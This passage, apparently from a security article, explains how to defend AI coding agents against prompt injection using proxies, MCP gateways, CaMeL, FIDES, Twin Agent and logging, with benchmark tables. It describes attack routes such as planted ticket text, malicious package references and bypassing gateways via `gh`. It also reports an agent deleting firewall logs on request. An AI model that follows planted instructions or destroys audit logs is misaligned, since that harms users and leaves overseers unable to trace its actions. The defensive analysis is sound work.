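The NSA advises having the proxy permit only specific addresses and access methods, which is stricter than a list of allowed domains. A team could, for example, allow downloads from one repository and refuse uploads anywhere else. The proxy has to decrypt encrypted traffic to enforce these rules, so the team then has to protect a machine that can read every credential the agent sends.

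Calls to MCP servers may also bypass the proxy. The application often makes these calls from outside the sandbox, so the agent can post a Slack message even if its commands have no internet access.

Code that the agent writes eventually leaves the sandbox too. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a hijacked agent that adds a reference to a malicious package in the code instead of installing it. When the build fails, the developer installs the missing package. The agent could also write a harmful web request into the program, to be sent from the build pipeline or from production. The agent's code therefore needs review even when the agent runs in a sandbox.

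### Filtering by author, and gateways

GitHub's lockdown mode removes one source of malicious instructions by hiding outsiders' text in public repositories from the agent. But the agent then can't read most bug reports on a public project, so lockdown suits an agent that works on tasks the maintainers write. It doesn't block a stranger's message that a maintainer pastes into an issue, or text from Sentry or Slack.

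A gateway is a program between MCP clients and servers that checks each call against the company's rules. It can restrict a sink, for instance by allowing Slack messages to one internal channel and refusing all others. These checks are useful because a valid credential may give access to a system without establishing which actions are authorised, as OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out.

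Kale argues that the July 2026 revision of MCP makes a gateway's job harder. The protocol no longer has sessions, so the gateway must inspect every call instead of checking only the start of a connection. Some useful rules, such as a ban on public posts once the agent has read customer data, also depend on earlier calls, so the gateway needs its own way to recognise that two requests belong to the same task.

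An agent can bypass a gateway's checks by using the `gh` command or a local server that communicates through standard input and output. Kale also warns that network monitoring tools miss attacks that begin on the developer's machine. One of his examples is MCP Apps, a feature that lets a server supply an interactive page inside the AI application. An attacker could use a tool to store a malicious script that runs when another user opens the page. The application displays these pages in a sandbox, which limits the damage.

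A gateway can't easily detect harmful content, even in the calls that pass through it. For example, opening a pull request with a customer's address in a code comment is a valid call to a permitted tool. The NSA describes MCP-aware security proxies as limited and still maturing, and advises caution when using them with sensitive data. Caution matters because a gateway can read everything the agent sends through it and may also hold the credentials for every service.

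### Deciding what to do before reading

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six design patterns, several of which have the agent choose its actions before it reads untrusted text. In one example, a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to their boss, John Doe. The assistant commits to two calls, one that reads the calendar and one that emails John Doe. An attacker who has planted text in a calendar entry can change what the email says, but can't change its recipient or add a third call.

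A stronger version, which Willison proposed in 2023 as the "Dual LLM" pattern, uses two models. A privileged model plans the work and calls tools but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads that text and has no tools. An ordinary program stores the quarantined model's answers under names such as `$VAR`, so the privileged model can pass `$VAR` to a tool without seeing what it contains.

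*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) identifies two systems that implement this pattern, CaMeL from Google DeepMind and FIDES from Microsoft. In CaMeL, the privileged model writes a complete program for the task. Suppose a developer asks such a system to fix the bug in ticket 42. A simplified version of the program might be:

```python
ticket = tracker.get_ticket(42)
part = ask(ticket, "Which part of the site is affected?",
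           choices=["login", "search", "payment"])
code = repo.read_folder(part)
patch = ask([ticket, code], "Write a patch for this bug.")
repo.open_pull_request("shop-website", patch)
```

The work then proceeds as follows:

1. The privileged model writes the program from the developer's request and the list of tools. It hasn't seen the ticket.
2. Ordinary software runs the first line and stores the ticket without showing it to the privileged model.
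3. The `ask` function sends the ticket to the quarantined model, which has to answer with one of the three permitted words.
4. The software reads the matching folder of code, and the quarantined model writes a patch.
5. Before opening the pull request, the software checks the call against a security policy, using its record of where the patch came from. The policy might require a person's approval because a stranger's ticket influenced the patch.

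If an attacker uses the ticket to request the contents of a private repository, the quarantined model may try to comply, but it can only return a wrong word or a bad patch. The program has no call that reads another repository, and the ticket can't add one. The design stops the attacker from controlling which tools the agent uses, but the patch may still be unsafe because the ticket could have led the quarantined model to include a backdoor.

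### Why debugging is hard to plan in advance

Few bugs can be fixed with a five-line program like this one. A developer's agent typically reproduces the problem, reads the error, picks a file to investigate, runs a test and revises its diagnosis. Each result determines the next step, and many of the results contain text that an outsider may have influenced. The program above stops if the patch fails its tests, unless the privileged model wrote instructions for that failure in advance. Letting the privileged model read the error would make the agent more flexible, but text planted in the error could then change the plan.

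*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer, where the next state is also hard to predict. The plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, the points at which a program chooses between courses of action. CaMeL's plans for AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks, averaged 5 calls and 4 branches. About 24 of the 40 branches depended on a model's answer, so hostile text could still push the agent from one planned course to another. A coding agent that had to plan for every test result would face a similar problem, although debugging differs from operating a computer.

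Beurer-Kellner and colleagues propose a design for coding agents in which a quarantined model converts untrusted documentation into a strictly formatted description of the functions it covers, with method names limited to, say, 30 characters. A planted paragraph is unlikely to survive this conversion, but the agent also loses the explanations and examples, which are often the reason for reading documentation. A bug report would lose even more, because the useful part is usually a description of what went wrong.

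### FIDES and the cost of labels

FIDES, described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), doesn't require a complete plan in advance. It gives every piece of data two labels, one for whether the data is trusted and one for who may read it. Anything made from several pieces carries the restrictions of all of them. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one document and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both. If either document is untrusted, so is the summary.

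Ordinary software checks these labels before each tool call, using rules such as these:

- The agent may take a consequential action only if the information that led to it is trusted.
- It may send data through a channel only if everyone who can read the channel may read the data.

The second rule would have stopped the GitHub demonstration of May 2025, because anyone can read a public pull request but only the owner was supposed to read the private repositories. The rule doesn't depend on recognising the planted text, so an attacker gains nothing by rewording it.

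Under the first rule, an agent could do very little after reading one untrusted document. FIDES therefore hides untrusted results in variables, as CaMeL does, and leaves trusted results visible to the planning model. It can also have a quarantined model answer a narrow question about a hidden result. A yes-or-no answer contains one bit, which is too little for an instruction, so a policy can let the agent act on it.

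Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo's 97 tasks with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. The "basic" agent in the table runs an ordinary agent loop. The attack counts exclude cases that the benchmark wrongly recorded as successes.

| Agent | Successful attacks | Office tasks completed | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no label checks | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
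| Basic, with label checks | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, no label checks | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES, with label checks | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The completion rates are for runs without an attack. The checks stopped every attack in both agents, so the advantage of FIDES is that it completes more tasks. Even so, average completion across the four kinds of task falls from about 84% for the unprotected agent to 50% for FIDES with its checks. A better model reduces the loss. With o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, FIDES completed 68% of travel tasks instead of 41%, because o1 made better use of the variables. Current models may well do better still.

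Even a better model can't complete every task under FIDES, though. Many of the banking tasks told the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. FIDES blocked these by design, because the file was untrusted and its text would have decided what the agent did with the user's money. A request to fix the bug in a stranger's ticket likewise asks the agent to act on untrusted text.

The zero in the table also depends on correct labels. Costa and colleagues marked a type of data as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. A company has no such list of attacks to work from, and it can easily mislabel a Jira ticket that began as a stranger's email. They also assumed that all tool descriptions were trusted, so the results don't cover a malicious MCP server. The checks cover only data that the agent passes along directly, so someone who can see the order of its tool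 calls may still learn a little about the private data that influenced them.

The survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) adds that this kind of tracking often slows an agent considerably, which limits its use where people expect a quick response. Many of these systems ask the user whether to allow an action that breaks a policy. If actions often break policies, the developer is back to answering frequent approval prompts.

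### A design tested on real bug reports

*Twin Agent* (2026) tests a related design on coding. It starts with an agent that fixes bugs in SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real GitHub issues. The researchers made a hostile version in which the issues contain added instructions to write or delete a file.

The design divides the work between two agents. One only proposes commands, which the system never runs. The other, the Safe Agent, can run commands, and both agents see the output. The next command can depend on the last result, so working this way is much closer to ordinary debugging than following a plan fixed in advance.

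The shared output may be a weakness, because if a command prints a log or file that contains a stranger's text, the Safe Agent reads that text too. The planted instructions are also a fairly easy test, since an unwanted file is simple to detect. A patch with a subtle security hole would be harder to notice and more useful to an attacker.

### Logs, revocation and backups

A team also needs to detect and recover from attacks that get through. The NSA recommends logging every tool call with its exact inputs and the identity behind it. Where feasible, the log should also include a hash of the result, so an investigator can check whether a saved copy matches what the tool returned. The inputs may contain stolen credentials or customer data, so the team has to restrict who can read the log.

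The agent must not be able to change these records. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with agencies from the US, UK, Canada and New Zealand, gives an example. An employee asks an agent that installs software updates to apply a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it, even though the employee had no authority to ask for this. The guidance recommends giving agents no write access to logs and holding any request to delete them until a person approves it.

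Alerts are harder to design. A hijacked agent uses valid credentials, so each log entry looks legitimate, which delays detection, according to the guidance. A sequence of calls can reveal more than a single call, so a team could set an alert for any task that reads a private repository and then writes to a public one. It could also set an alert for any tool the agent has never used in this kind of work. The agencies also recommend automatic rules that reduce an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. An alert that arrives after a key has leaked can still give the team time to cancel the key before someone uses it.

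To revoke access quickly, the team needs a list of every credential the agent could have read, including those assigned to it and any left in project files. After cancelling a token, the team should try using it to confirm that the service rejects it. This test would have shown Cline that it had deleted the wrong token.

Backups belong in a separate account whose credentials never reach the machine where the agent runs. This separation would have preserved PocketOS's backups. The backup service should also keep older versions, since an agent that can write to a backup can overwrite it with damaged data. A delay before deletions take effect gives people time to notice a mistake.

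### What the governments' advice adds

The joint guidance, which the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) announced on 1 May, is the most cautious. Under it, organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never give them broad or unrestricted access. Read strictly, this would rule out an agent that searches a production log containing customers' details. It would keep private data away from agents more completely than any of the designs above, but it would also exclude much of the work developers connect agents to do.

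The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also suggest dividing duties between roles such as "Reader" and "Actuator", much as the Dual LLM pattern separates the model that reads from the model that acts. They say that designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when an action needs a person's approval.

Some of the guidance would be difficult to follow. It lists outgoing network connections among the actions that need human approval, but a coding agent makes these constantly. Requiring approval only for each new destination would be more workable. Another recommendation is that agents consider how far they can trust a data source when they make decisions. This leaves the judgement to the model, which is what attackers try to manipulate with planted text.

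The NSA's MCP guidance comes closer to FIDES. It advises companies to place tools and models in separate trust zones, and to block or restrict the forwarding of inputs whose source is unclear or may be a user. It doesn't explain how software can identify the source after a model has rewritten the text, a problem FIDES addresses with labels. The NSA also recommends scanning tool outputs for forbidden keywords and hidden instructions, but adaptive attackers easily got past such scanners in tests by Nasr and colleagues, so scanning is at most a useful extra.

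The NSA prefers local MCP servers for private data, to reduce leaks. But a local server's code normally has the same access to the machine as the developer, so this advice is sound only if each tool is also sandboxed, as the NSA recommends.

### One team, step by step

Suppose a team connects one agent to GitHub, Sentry, Slack, email and AWS, and the agent can also run commands and open any web page. Under the earlier assumptions, it has five sources, four stores of private data and five sinks, which gives 5 × 4 × 5 = 100 paths for data theft. The table shows how many of these paths remain if the team then fixes bugs in a public repository and adds one defence at a time.

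| Defence added | Sources left | Private data left | Sinks left | Theft paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | GitHub, Sentry, Slack, email, web | GitHub, Slack, AWS, email | GitHub, Slack, AWS, email, web | 100 |
| Disconnect the mailbox | GitHub, Sentry, Slack, web | GitHub, Slack, AWS | GitHub, Slack, AWS, web | 48 |
| Sandbox with a short list of permitted addresses | GitHub, Sentry, Slack | GitHub, Slack, AWS | GitHub, Slack, AWS | 27 |
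| Narrow credentials | GitHub, Sentry, Slack | Slack, one AWS log | GitHub, Slack | 12 |
| Gateway that allows Slack posts only in one internal channel | GitHub, Sentry, Slack | Slack, one AWS log | GitHub | 6 |
| Separate sessions, with no reading of Slack | None in the session that fixes the bug | One AWS log | GitHub | 0 |

The narrow credentials are a GitHub token for the public repository and an AWS role that can only search the login service's log. The sandbox row applies when the permitted addresses are the model's own service and a store of packages the team has reviewed, and the agent reaches GitHub, Slack and AWS only through the gateway.

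In the last row, one session reads the GitHub issue and the Sentry report. It has no private data and can't send anything out. It fills in a form with fixed choices, and ordinary software passes the form to a second session. The second session searches the log, changes the code and opens a pull request.

The count of zero covers only the paths in the original model, in which AWS held no text from outsiders. A login log may well record whatever a visitor typed as a username. If it does, the log is both a source of outsiders' text and a store of private data, and one path leads from it to the public pull request. The developer can close that path by searching the log personally and passing lines to the agent, as with ticket 42. Those lines could still contain planted text, but the agent would have no private data to leak.

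The attacker can still try to influence the code. A false entry in the form might send the agent to the wrong part of the program, and a planted log line might lead it to weaken a security check. A person therefore has to review the pull request, and the pipeline has to test it without access to secrets. An agent can also break the code without an attacker, but the repository's rule against direct changes to the main branch keeps the mistake out of the product until someone merges it.

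A malicious MCP server could undo several of these steps, because it receives data directly and its code may run outside the sandbox, so the team also needs a list of permitted servers. The internal Slack channel is also worth checking, since the agent could post log data there that some members aren't entitled to see.

The full arrangement makes the agent slower and less helpful. It can't look up the Slack thread in which a colleague explained the bug, so the developer has to find it. If the second session could read Slack again, a guest's message could lead the agent to copy internal messages or log data into the public pull request. The team could prevent both leaks by limiting the agent to channels without guests, partner companies or bots, as long as colleagues don't paste customers' messages into them.
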